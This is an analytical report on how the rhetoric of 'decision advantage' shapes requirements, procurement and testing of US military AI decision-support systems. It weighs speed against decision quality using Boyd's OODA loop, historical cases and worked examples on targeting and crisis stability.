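# How the rhetoric of decision advantage shapes requirements for military AI

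## What is decision advantage, and how does a phrase become a requirement?

Decision advantage is a military term for the ability to make and carry out better or faster decisions than an opponent. Defence ministries, generals and suppliers use it to explain why armed forces should buy artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that software that sorts sensor data, picks out possible targets or proposes plans should let a commander act before the enemy can respond. American officials have also used two older, stronger terms for the same aim, decision superiority and decision dominance.

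A phrase from a speech can shape a machine through the written documents armed forces use to buy equipment. An official writes down what the system must do, and a supplier builds to that text. If the text includes a time limit but nothing about mistakes, the supplier has little reason to spend money on anything except meeting the time limit.

### Better decisions and faster ones

Nearly all the official definitions contain two aims, that decisions be better and that they take effect in time. In *Joint Vision 2020* (2000), the US joint staff, which plans for the American armed services together, defined decision superiority as "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react". The required speed depends on the opponent, so the definition gives no number. The joint staff also warned that more information does not automatically produce decision superiority. It held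 that organisation, doctrine, training and command arrangements mattered equally, and that information systems create confusion of their own.

In 2021 General John Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, described decision dominance as a commander's ability to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary". He called this "a developing definition", as Breaking Defense reported in *Army's New Aim Is 'Decision Dominance'* (2021). In its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), the Department of Defense called decision advantage "a competitive condition" characterised by five outcomes: awareness of the battlefield, adaptive planning, "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains", resilient supply, and efficient business operations. Business operations don't involve deciding faster than an enemy, so by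 2023 the phrase could justify software for an accounts office as well as for an artillery battery. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said decision advantage was the department's "main reason" for bringing AI into its operations, according to ExecutiveGov (2023).

Pentagon officials now speak of "information and decision advantage". *The Pentagon wants decision advantage. Is that enough?* (Air Force Times, 2026) explains the phrase as the ability to make informed decisions "quicker and more accurately than an adversary".

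The two aims, speed and quality, can conflict. An officer who waits ten minutes for a second image may avoid hitting the wrong building but may also lose the target. When officials shorten the phrase, they usually drop quality. The Association of the United States Army reported in *Army Seeks 'Decision Dominance' Over Fast-Moving Enemy* that an Army general named Ryan told an audience that running the decision loop faster than the adversary was "perhaps the most important thing" the Army could do for its fighters. Other soldiers resist this emphasis on speed. *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, an article published by the U.S. Army, attributes the advantage to commanders who understand their tools and challenge their own assumptions. In an interview with Air Force Times, retired Army officer John Spencer put the cohesion of the team ahead of the speed of its decisions.

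"Speed" is ambiguous too. In 2021 remarks that Breaking Defense recorded, General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, used it for both how fast the Army fights and how fast it develops equipment. In an exercise the year before, the Army had engaged targets in tens of seconds where it had once needed tens of minutes. It was also getting from a list of desired characteristics to equipment in soldiers' hands in as little as three years. Faster engagement leaves less time for whoever checks a target, while faster development leaves less time for the engineers who check the software. In 2023 the Department of Defense also wanted the second kind of speed, with deployment speed "measured in hours or days, not months or years".

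### The systems in question

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and judging the result. A drone camera picks up a vehicle, an analyst works out what it is, an officer decides whether orders and the law allow an attack, someone chooses a weapon, a crew fires, and an analyst studies new images to see what happened. Software can save time at any of these steps. Sending an image across a network in two seconds instead of two minutes takes no judgement away from anyone, but cutting the officer's check by the same amount reduces the judgement that goes into deciding whether the attack is allowed.

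Most of the AI systems in this report are decision-support systems, software that sorts information or proposes options for a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from intricate decision trees. Developers now train them on large volumes of data. The paper places them within the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of a contest as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software first helps with observing and orienting, for example by picking tanks out of video or merging radar and radio reports into one picture. It can then help with deciding by generating and ranking courses of action, which are proposed plans for reaching a military objective, including the forces, timing and risks involved.

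The person at the end of this process is supposed to carry out human review, which means checking the machine's output with enough time and information to reject it. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, among the common objections to decision-support systems. Because of this bias, a person's presence in the process does not show that any review took place.

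### From a speech to a fielded system

A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do, and it can bind a programme or supplier. A solicitation is a public request for suppliers to bid. It is called a tender in Britain and a request for proposals in translations of Chinese documents. Test and evaluation checks, before and after fielding, whether a system does what its makers claim under realistic conditions. These documents differ considerably in how binding they are.

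| Stage | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or strategy | States an aim and the reasons for it | No supplier, and officials only loosely |
| Directive or memorandum | Orders officials to act, often by a date | The department's own officials, within the law |
| Requirement | States what a system must do | The programme making the purchase |
| Solicitation | Invites bids and explains how officials will judge them | Bidders who want to win, and the officials who judge them |
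| Experiment | Tries out prototypes and produces figures | Nobody, until someone writes the figures into another document |
| Contract | Sets out what the supplier delivers and for what payment | The supplier and the government |
| Test and evaluation | Compares the system with its requirement and with realistic use | The programme, where rules make a pass the condition for fielding |

Much of the writing on decision advantage sits in the top row. The joint staff stated that *Joint Vision 2020* did not list systems to develop or buy. The UK Ministry of Defence intended *Developing Command and Control* (2025) to "inform" work on command systems up to about 2030, and left a practical implementation plan for later. Neither document contains requirements that a supplier could breach. Guidance further down the chain can also be non-binding. The US Air Force has a detailed guidebook for buying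 AI, but Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that it is an informal guide, not an instruction, so programme offices follow it inconsistently.

The stages do not always follow the order in the table. Murray wanted experiments to come before requirements because of what had gone wrong in earlier Army programmes. The Army had promised that Future Combat Systems would let commanders "see first, understand first, act first", but cancelled the programme in 2009. Murray had collected the Army's studies of that failure and others, and told Breaking Defense that one major factor was fixing performance requirements before anyone understood the technologies or how they would fit together. On that account, setting a number too early does harm even when the aim is sound. Experimenting first also has a risk, since whatever the experimenters happened to measure is likely to become the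 requirement.

As Courtney describes their manual, American test officials want the government to test AI on data independent of the contractor's training data, because otherwise the results may only show that the model has memorized its training examples. Officials also increasingly ask for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. But each American service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers start again and don't have to read the Air Force's case.

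The United States changed how it sets military requirements in 2025. For 22 years requirements had gone through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), a central process for approving what the services said they needed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered its end on 20 August 2025, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Department of Defense order, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), made each service responsible for its own requirements and gave officials 120 days to withdraw the old manuals. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which used to validate the services' requirements, must now rank the joint force's main operational problems once a year. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board takes up some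 of those problems and recommends funding for promising solutions. Because the services now write most of the text that says what a system must do, the effect of a slogan on American requirements has to be looked for mainly in their documents.

### Four routes by which words take effect

A phrase in a strategy can shape a programme through the metrics the programme must report. An engagement is easy to time, and a figure such as McConville's "tens of seconds" is easy to quote in a speech. Judging whether a decision was good requires establishing what the right decision would have been, which may take weeks of investigation and may prove impossible. A programme that has to report progress every quarter will therefore tend to report time. Elise Annett, a researcher at the US National Defense University, expects speed to be decisive in future wars. Annett's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence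 and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) nevertheless calls for measures of decision quality, including how well commanders can control escalation.

Another route is the scored criterion, a quality that earns a bidder points and so affects who wins the contract. Suppose officials give 40 points out of 100 for response time and 5 for showing the operator how certain the software is. Suppliers are free to work on showing uncertainty, but one with a limited budget will put its engineers on response time, and may lose the contract if it doesn't.

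Deadlines for adopting AI put more pressure on the officials who approve it than on the technology. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Courtney found, however, that the American military services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. Meeting the deadline would require officials to authorise models faster or someone to bypass the authorisation process.

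The power to waive rules is the hardest of the four to see from outside. A waiver removes a condition imposed by another rule, such as a review or a test, but adds nothing to the requirement that a supplier receives, and the record of it may be one line in a meeting's minutes. The board created by the same memorandum can waive the department's own rules but not an act of Congress.

A related approach still requires approval but moves it earlier. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), a plan for linking the services' sensors and commanders, anticipates that AI tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". A commander would decide in advance which actions are allowed when a certain event occurs, and so would approve them before knowing the facts of the case.

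### What one short requirement leaves out

A hypothetical requirement for a planning tool reads, "The system shall recommend options within 30 seconds." It sets a time limit and calls for more than one option, and the word "recommend" implies that a person decides, but it specifies little else.

The sentence does not specify when the clock starts, which could be when a sensor detects something, when the data reach the server, or when an officer presses a key. It also does not specify what share of runs must meet the limit or under what conditions, so a supplier might pass on a good network and fail on a jammed one. It sets no error rate and no minimum time for the officer to check the result. It does not require the software to show its uncertainty, or allow it to return no option when the data are too poor. It includes no planned pause where the process stops until a person or a test allows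 it to continue, and it gives no one the right to stop the process altogether.

A requirement that limits the time a tool takes should also limit its error rate. Suppose supplier A's tool produces a plan in 25 seconds, but one plan in five is unusable. Supplier B's tool takes 40 seconds, and one plan in fifty is unusable. Only tool A meets the speed requirement. If an officer needs 120 seconds to check each plan, catches every bad one, and then runs the tool again, each attempt takes 145 seconds with tool A and 160 seconds with tool B. Getting a usable plan takes an average of 1.25 attempts with tool A, or about 181 seconds, and about 1.02 attempts with tool B, or 163 seconds. The officer therefore gets a usable plan about 18 seconds sooner on average with tool B, even though it fails the speed requirement.

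The result reverses if the officer stops checking. Tool A then produces a plan in 25 seconds and tool B in 40, but one in five of tool A's plans is bad. A 30-second limit therefore favors buying tool A and, once the army owns it, makes skipping the check the easiest way to save time. Whoever wrote the requirement may have wanted neither. Good testers would discover the error rate and could report it, but the requirement sets no error rate at which the tool fails.

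### How to tell whether the rhetoric did it

Suppose an army publishes that requirement a year after its chief of staff gives a speech on decision dominance. The speech may have caused the requirement, or the programme office may have already wanted a 30-second tool and used the chief's phrase to get it funded.

The best evidence that the phrase shaped a requirement would be a directive ordering programmes to pursue decision advantage, followed by a drafting record in which officials cite that directive as their reason for a number, such as a time limit. Dates matter too, since a time limit that was in a draft before a speech about decision advantage cannot have come from that speech. Where drafts are secret, comparing programmes can provide some evidence. If two programmes face the same threat and use similar technology, but only the one under the directive acquires a speed target, the directive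 is a plausible cause. A target that no operational study supports would also suggest that the directive was the cause.

Shared wording is much weaker evidence. Officials copy approved phrases into documents of every kind to show that a programme fits the strategy. The phrase has also stayed the same while the policy around it changed, so it cannot by itself explain the change. In a 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense used decision advantage to argue for quick adoption, but reserved wide adoption for tools that had succeeded "after rigorous testing". Officials still use the phrase in 2026, under a leadership that has given a board the power to waive the department's own rules.

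There are also four rival explanations for why an army would ask for speed even if nobody had coined the term "decision advantage". One is that threats have become faster. The UK Ministry of Defence expects cheap drones, loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target) and precision weapons to shorten the time an enemy needs to find and strike a target. If this is the cause, time limits should be tightest in air defence, where a missile's flight time sets the limit, and loose or absent in work such as planning next month's supplies.

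Another problem is data volume. The Department of Defense warned in 2022 that the growing supply of data threatened to overwhelm the joint force's ability to collect and combine it. DefenseScoop reported that Colonel Mike Kaloostian, an Army officer working on command systems, tied decision dominance directly to the ability to sift battlefield data. An army with this problem needs software that filters and merges data, and its requirements should specify how much the system can process but need not call for faster human decisions.

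Vendors also have an interest in the term. In *AI in theatre* (2025), The Strategist carried an article on "decision advantage at machine tempo", in a series that Microsoft supported. The article urged investment in secure cloud computing, though it conceded that speed alone guarantees nothing. Sponsorship does not make the argument wrong, but it means that the term reaches officials partly through firms with something to sell. Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, a large supplier of military data software, without further scrutiny. A requirement that closely matched the features of one existing product would suggest that a vendor had shaped it.

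The last rival explanation is general procurement reform. Critics had wanted to abolish JCIDS for reasons unrelated to AI. One of them, writing in Breaking Defense (2025), called the system "a cathedral of paperwork" and complained above all that it separated what the services needed from the money to pay for it. That complaint applies to trucks as much as to targeting software. If an order shortens reviews for both, procurement reform is enough to explain it, but if it shortens them only for AI, the language of decision advantage becomes a more likely cause.

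## Why do militaries believe the faster side wins, and when is it true?

The belief that the faster side wins is older than military AI. American officers took it largely from John Boyd, a fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force in 1975, and planners have since applied it to computer networks, intelligence work and AI. "Advantage" has not always meant the same thing. Boyd put most weight on how well each side understands its situation, while Jennifer Sims, a scholar of intelligence, emphasizes what each side knows. People who borrowed their vocabulary often kept the emphasis on speed but left out understanding.

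### Boyd's loop

Boyd explained his ideas in briefings and wrote very little. Air University Press published a 1987 version of his slides as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). The slides start from air combat, where a fighter that gains and loses energy quickly can choose when to engage. Boyd generalised from this that a force should keep up a "faster tempo or rhythm" than its opponent if it wants to win. Ideally, it would get inside the opponent's OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop.

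Boyd did argue for speed, but officers who quote him often leave out his reason. He thought a faster rhythm worked because it confused the opponent about what was happening. Suppose a battalion moves every 20 minutes and its opponent needs 30 minutes to get from a sighting to an attack. Every attack lands on ground the battalion has already left. The opponent's officers lose confidence in their reports, and start to overreact to some and ignore others. Boyd wanted to cause this confusion both by acting faster and by slowing the opponent down. Deception or a jammed radio can slow the opponent without making one's own side any faster.

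On a later slide Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop", because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant the heritage, tradition and experience through which a person interprets events. A commander who wrongly expects an attack from the north will look north, and a faster loop only sends the reserves to the wrong place sooner. *Speed versus Quickness*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about Boyd's ideas, describes a contest in which side A slowly prepares an elaborate deception and watches whether side B believes it. B reacts quickly, but in the wrong direction. The post concludes that Boyd would have credited A with the quicker loop, since A controlled the pace of events even though B's cycles were faster.

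Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, adds that rapidity for Boyd included knowing "when to speed up or slow down". Hammond also records that Boyd ranked people first, ideas second and things third. Boyd expected much of a force's speed to come from commanders and subordinates who see a situation alike and so need fewer messages. Developing that shared view takes years of training together, which an official can't easily write into a software solicitation.

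Boyd is partly responsible for the simpler reading. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing the loop as a sequence of four steps in 1989 and sketched a fuller version only in the 1990s. If the loop is a sequence, a programme can time each step and try to reduce the total, but that total is a poor guide to who is winning if orientation affects all the other steps.

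### Networks and speed of command

In *Joint Vision 2010* (1996), the US joint staff described the advantage it wanted as information superiority, the ability to collect, process and pass on information while denying an enemy the ability to do the same. This would support four aims: dominant maneuver, precision engagement, focused logistics and full-dimensional protection. A follow-up, *Concept for Future Joint Operations*, expanded on them to provide "a more detailed foundation for follow-on capabilities assessments", so planners were already turning the vision into a standard for judging equipment.

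Speed became central with Cebrowski and Garstka's *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article by a vice admiral and a civilian colleague in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They called it "speed of command". A network would give scattered units the same picture of the battle, so that they could coordinate without waiting for detailed orders. They would then change the situation so quickly that the enemy ran out of useful responses, which supporters of the idea called "lockout". The model came from business, where VHS had shut out its rival videotape format, Betamax.

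Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, objected to the use of business studies to show that information systems would dominate war. The analogy is weak because a company that loses a market usually stops spending money on it, whereas people who lose a battle may go home and plant bombs. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, later recalled that Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College had asked whether network-centric warfare would work against an opponent of similar strength. Smith, in *Network-Centric Warfare: What's the Point?*, observed that many accounts focused on the network and its technology. A force can command quickly and still lack a clear idea of what it wants to achieve.

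*Joint Vision 2020* adopted the joint staff's term decision superiority, defined as better decisions that take effect faster than an opponent can react. In operations without an enemy, the definition requires only "a tempo that allows the force to shape the situation", or to react to changes and accomplish its mission. For example, a unit delivering food after a flood is fast enough if the food arrives before people go hungry. The staff hoped for a "frictional imbalance", in which American forces would suffer less confusion than their enemies, but did not promise to eliminate confusion.

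The opening campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq gave supporters some evidence. The Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* concluded from them that network-centric warfare worked, citing measures such as sorties per target and the time from seeing a target to destroying it. It conceded that American forces had been fighting "markedly inferior military forces". The measures also cover only strikes on targets, and opponents in both wars kept fighting for years after the opening campaigns despite faster strikes.

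The idea affected what the United States bought. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* lists the Littoral Combat Ship, the DDG-1000 destroyer, the Army's Future Combat Systems and the F-35 fighter among the platforms that planners expected to serve in a networked "system of systems". It also attributes the idea's appeal to the promise of eliminating the fog of war, a promise the joint staff had been careful not to make.

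### Decision advantage as knowledge

The phrase "decision advantage" has a separate history in intelligence. In 2008 the US Director of National Intelligence used it in *Vision 2015*, a plan for the country's intelligence agencies, to describe what the agencies should give the officials they serve. The plan quotes Sims, who argued that an information edge over an adversary can "dissolve a decision-maker's quandary and allow him to act". *Vision 2015* treats speed as one technique that may produce an advantage, alongside secrecy, relevance and collaboration.

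The plan's historical examples are mostly about knowing something early. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, American codebreakers learned enough about Japanese intentions that the Navy could ambush the fleet that had set a trap for it. In 1967 analysts correctly forecast when the Six-Day War would start, how long it would last and who would win. The forecast helped the president limit American involvement and avoid a larger confrontation with the Soviet Union, so the advantage in that case was being able to hold back.

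Sims developed the theory in a 2022 book, *Decision Advantage*. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-3 ~ Creating decision advantage with Jennifer Sims* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, quotes its definition, "having more options than an opponent has", together with the capacity to choose among them with greater certainty, timeliness and impact. Timing is in there, but as one quality of a choice among several. Sims derives four requirements from 11 historical cases, which run from the Spanish Armada to Czechoslovakia in 1938:

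- a superior ability to collect relevant information;
- enough distance between collectors and current policy for them to discover things nobody expected;
- better transmission of intelligence and strategy between collectors and decision-makers;
- a better ability to keep chosen things secret.

Faster networks would help with transmission but do little to give collectors distance from policy, which requires paying some people to look where no commander has asked them to. Georgetown University's *Intel in International Politics with Dr. Jennifer Sims* summarises the finding of Sims's book: an intelligence advantage can help competitors beat otherwise stronger opponents. But as Rocky Mountain Navy notes, the book is about strategy and does not spell out how the theory applies to tactics. Anyone who uses Sims's phrase to justify faster targeting software has to make that argument separately.

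### The Army's decision dominance

By 2021 the US Army held that speed, range and convergence (the linking of different systems and institutions) would lead to decision dominance, which would in turn lead to overmatch, a decisive superiority over the enemy. Breaking Defense put this formula to General Murray in an interview. Murray counted stationing troops and supplies near a likely war in advance as part of range, which lets forces arrive sooner without anyone deciding faster.

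When Murray spoke at length, he addressed the quality of decisions as well as their speed. In Mönch's *Service and Joint Insights from Commander, Army Futures Command*, he described speed as how quickly the Army could make "the very best" decision, though not a perfect one, before an opponent did. He defined decision dominance as acting both faster and "more effectively", which Breaking Defense called a variant of Boyd's loop.

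The shorter versions left out parts of the definition. The U.S. Army's *AFC's Murray talks leading modernization, decision dominance* keeps "faster than any adversary" but omits "more effectively". Murray himself spoke in April 2021 of the ability "to sense first, to understand first, to decide first", according to AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* (2021). General Ryan told the AUSA audience that a faster loop mattered "even" at the strategic level. Small Wars Journal's *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) defines the term as "the power to understand, decide, and act faster than the enemy".

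The missing adverb on the web page matters because without it, understanding becomes one more step to complete quickly, whereas for Boyd it governed the other steps. The omission may have been only a press officer's attempt to shorten the sentence. Breaking Defense singled out "understand first" as the most arrogant part of the slogan for Future Combat Systems, and was uneasy to see similar language return. Others who use this vocabulary kept both speed and quality as aims. The Sixteenth Air Force's *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* asks for "faster and better decisions", and *More than Half the Battle* (2021), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, calls for forces to act on information faster "and with greater accuracy" than an opponent.

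### Working out a time window

The case for speed is strongest when the enemy has already attacked and the time left to respond is physically fixed. Suppose a radar detects an incoming missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second. It will arrive in 60 seconds. If the defending crew needs 90 seconds to decide whether to fire, the missile will hit them first, however good their decision would have been. If software cuts the decision to 45 seconds, they can fire 15 seconds before impact.

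The 45-second decision helps only if the interceptor can reach the missile in the remaining 15 seconds. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds, the crew has to decide within 40, and the 45-second system fails as the 90-second one does. The requirement should therefore limit the whole response, from detection to interception, and the limit for the decision should be derived from that. Once the crew can decide within 40 seconds, deciding faster brings little benefit until it leaves time for a second shot. The crew would have to decide within 20 seconds to see the first interceptor miss and send another that also takes 20 seconds.

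If the target is a building that will stand in the same place for weeks, such as an ammunition store, cutting the decision from two days to two minutes may not make a strike any more likely to hit it. The cut also removes two days in which an analyst might have found out that the enemy had emptied the store or that families were sheltering in it. But if the real target is a meeting inside the building, the time available to strike is the length of the meeting, so the people writing a requirement have to identify the target correctly before they set a time limit.

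Many targets lie between the missile and the building. Suppose a rocket launcher stays at each firing position for 20 minutes on average, and is equally likely to leave in any minute. The chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−t/20), which gives these figures:

| Time from detection to strike | Chance that the launcher is still there |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5% |
| 10 minutes | 61% |
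| 1 minute | 95% |
| 10 seconds | 99% |

Cutting the response time from an hour to ten minutes adds 56 percentage points to the chance of hitting the launcher, which turns a hopeless task into a reasonable one. Cutting it from one minute to ten seconds adds only 4 points and removes 50 seconds of checking. If an army considers hitting a bus as bad as letting a launcher escape, it should keep those 50 seconds whenever the extra checking would expose a mistaken target in more than about 4 in 100 cases.

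The number of targets also matters. If twenty drones reach a base over the course of a minute and one operator needs ten seconds to assess each, the operator can assess only six. At three seconds each, the operator could assess all twenty. More operators would also help against many drones, but not against a single drone that appears five seconds away. For a thousand fixed buildings, by contrast, ten teams that each take two days per building would need 200 days, and the army could halve that by adding ten more teams, without shortening any of the checks.

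Cyber defenders also have little time to act, and their mistakes often do little harm. Wrongly disconnecting a laptop, for example, may stop its user from working for an afternoon. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) gives hourly or daily updates to models of cyber threats as an example of a strategy built on being faster. If attackers change their methods at a random moment, defenders who update daily wait 12 hours on average for the next update, and those who update hourly wait 30 minutes.

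### The evidence from wars

Grossman, a data scientist, and Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, treat "faster" and "better" as separate strategies that an armed force can combine. One of their cases is British air defence in the Second World War, where controllers used a simple rule called the Tizzy angle to plot a fighter's course towards a bomber. The rule saved several minutes and raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when controllers knew the bomber's altitude. It improved both speed and accuracy in a task where a late answer was useless.

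Another case is a system that the National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs. It combined intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids, and processed them inside the country. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach soldiers now took hours or minutes. Most of that time was saved in collecting, processing and delivering the information, which did not require officers to think faster.

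In Ukraine, drone crews reportedly used a method called pixel-lock to counter Russian jamming. An operator outside the jammed area picks a target on the drone's camera image, and software finds the same patch of pixels in each new frame and steers towards it. Because the operator's radio link is gone, the software has to react from one frame to the next without human help. This is good evidence that machine speed matters in guidance, but it is little evidence about the value of faster targeting decisions, because the operator has already chosen what to hit.

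Ukraine also shows the value of changing equipment quickly. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how developers updated Delta, the country's battlefield information system, while units were using it, delivering changes in days instead of months. Kreps concludes that speed is necessary for an advantage but not sufficient.

Kreps's example of what can go wrong comes from air defence, where the case for speed is strongest. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. Investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. The crew believed they were facing an attack, and if they had been right, delay could have been fatal. A time limit would have been reasonable for such a system, but it would not have helped the crew identify the aircraft.

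General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw a need for speed across warfare. *How Relevant Is the Speed of Relevance*, published in The Strategy Bridge, examines a passage in which he wrote that information operations, space and cyber capabilities and ballistic missiles had "accelerated the speed of war". Even if he is right, some gains from speed disappear when the enemy speeds up too. A crew that can decide before a missile arrives is better off whether or not the enemy can do the same. But the advantage Boyd described depends on being faster than the enemy. If two armies both cut their decision cycle from 30 minutes to 10, neither gets inside the other's loop, and each has 20 fewer minutes to notice a mistake.

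### Prediction, judgment and uncertainty

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that AI makes prediction easier. Prediction here means using data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgment, which means deciding what one wants and what one would give up to get it. As prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to perform well where data are plentiful and people can settle the judgment in advance, but they think many of war's most important decisions do not meet those conditions.

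Their argument helps explain why missile defence suits automation. Engineers can collect many radar tracks, and a crew can agree before a voyage that its goal is to protect the ship. A government deciding whether to bomb a capital city has few comparable cases, and its ministers may disagree about what the war is for, which faster predictions won't settle.

Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, reaches a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, drawing on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Gallitelli stresses that enemies react, that courage and will are hard to measure, and that much wartime information is wrong. Predictions from past events fail when an opponent does something new, as Germany did with its mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine did with the strength of its resistance in 2022.

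Gallitelli's main warning about numbers comes from Vietnam. Captured ground meant little in that war, so the department of Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and it did not measure how determined the Viet Cong were. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. Response time is harder to exaggerate than a body count, but it is appealing for the same reason, which is that it is easy to measure.

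The argument from uncertainty has good replies. Gallitelli also wants speed, and holds that the naval maxim of striking effectively first applies to every kind of warfare. He cites Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which found force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates useful in explaining outcomes, so war is at least partly calculable. Waiting also creates uncertainty, because a launcher can move, and knowing exactly where it was an hour ago is nearly worthless.

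The disagreement is often about whether waiting would bring new information. If a drone will pass over in ten minutes and show whether a truck carries rockets or refugees, a commander who can safely wait that long should do so. If no new information is coming, waiting only makes the existing information older, but a fixed time limit is the same in both cases.

### Speed in a crisis

Two governments that are close to war but not yet fighting have a different problem. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which software detects unusual ship movements near a disputed strait, merges satellite, radar and electronic data, and issues an alert that the other side may be preparing to launch missiles. Other software moves missile defences and prepares options for a first strike. Within minutes, political leaders have a briefing with confidence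 scores and recommendations, though no one yet knows for certain what the ships are doing.

Watson, of the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, calls the result a stability paradox. Faster systems improve precision and coordination in battle but leave leaders less time to deliberate, send signals and correct errors. Watson writes that Chinese strategists also want to act before an adversary can organize a response, so each side has reason to fear the other's speed. Watson draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who showed that two sides that don't want war may still have reason to attack first if both think waiting makes them vulnerable.

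For example, suppose a leader rates the harm from starting a war at 60, on any scale, and the harm from being hit first at 100. Waiting does no harm if the other side stays peaceful, so attacking looks better only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%. If the enemy then acquires faster weapons that would destroy more before the leader could respond, the harm from being hit first might rise to 150, and attacking would look better at any chance above 40%. A leader who puts the chance at 50% would have waited before but would strike now, although the evidence about the enemy's intentions is the same. The enemy can do the same calculation and raise its own estimate of the chance of being attacked.

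By the same arithmetic, if faster air defences cut the loss from being hit first to 80, down from 150, a leader would wait unless the chance of attack was above 75 in 100. Faster defences can therefore make a crisis safer, even though faster attacks make it more dangerous. But one network of sensors and software may serve both, and an opponent cannot easily tell which it is for. Processing warnings faster may also leave leaders more time to decide, provided they use it.

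Watson wants armed forces to keep their speed but stay able to regulate their own tempo. The argument rests on a hypothetical crisis and earlier theory, without experiments, so it explains how speed could start a war but not how likely that is. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the intelligence agencies cite in *Vision 2015* as a success, offers some support for caution. Photographs gave President Kennedy early warning of the Soviet missiles, and he and his advisers then spent days debating what to do.

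### Which tasks justify a speed requirement?

A speed requirement makes sense when something outside the army's control sets a deadline, a late answer is useless, and people have decided beforehand what a good answer would be. It is easier to justify if someone can quickly undo a mistake. The tasks that officials group under decision advantage vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Task | What sets the time limit | Case for a speed requirement |
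|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile or drone | Its flight time | Strong, if the requirement also limits wrong identifications |
| Disconnecting an infected computer | How fast the intruder spreads | Strong, if staff can quickly restore the connection |
| Steering a drone to a target that a person has chosen | How fast the drone and target move | Strong for the steering, absent for the choice of target |
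| Striking a mobile launcher | How long it stays in place | Good until further cuts add little to the chance of a hit |
| Striking a fixed building | Often nothing | Weak, unless the target is something inside that will soon leave |
| Planning an operation | The enemy's pace and the troops' own | Depends on evidence about both |
| Deciding whether to start or widen a war | Often the fear of being hit first | Very weak, and a minimum time for deliberation may be more useful |

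Planning is the hardest of these to judge, and much of the new software is meant to help with it. Boyd's argument could justify a fast planning tool if a slower staff would keep reacting to positions the enemy had already left. A programme office that wants a plan in 30 seconds should therefore be able to say how quickly the enemy acts and what else slows its own side down. If troops need twelve hours to receive orders, refuel and move, cutting planning time from five minutes to 30 seconds brings the attack forward by only four and a half minutes.

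## What did the US orders of 2026 require, and what became of testing?

The US Department of Defense subtitled its 2023 AI strategy "Accelerating Decision Advantage". Only one of the five outcomes listed under that phrase, the one on kill chains, mentions speed, and it calls for precision too. In January 2026 the department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued a new AI strategy on the principle that "speed wins". It required officials to report how fast they were deploying AI and let a new board waive rules that slowed them down. Seven months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that the staff of the office that oversees weapons tests be cut by about half.

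### Responsible use in the 2023 strategy

In its 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense drew its priorities as a pyramid, with good data at the base, analytics in the middle and "Responsible AI" at the top. Responsible AI meant designing and using AI according to the department's ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department called sound test processes "imperative" for this. An appendix listed questions for data managers, including how they measured error, whether the error was tolerable for the purpose, and whether the purpose required data with less delay. An official who answered those questions before writing a time limit could justify the limit and give an error rate with it.

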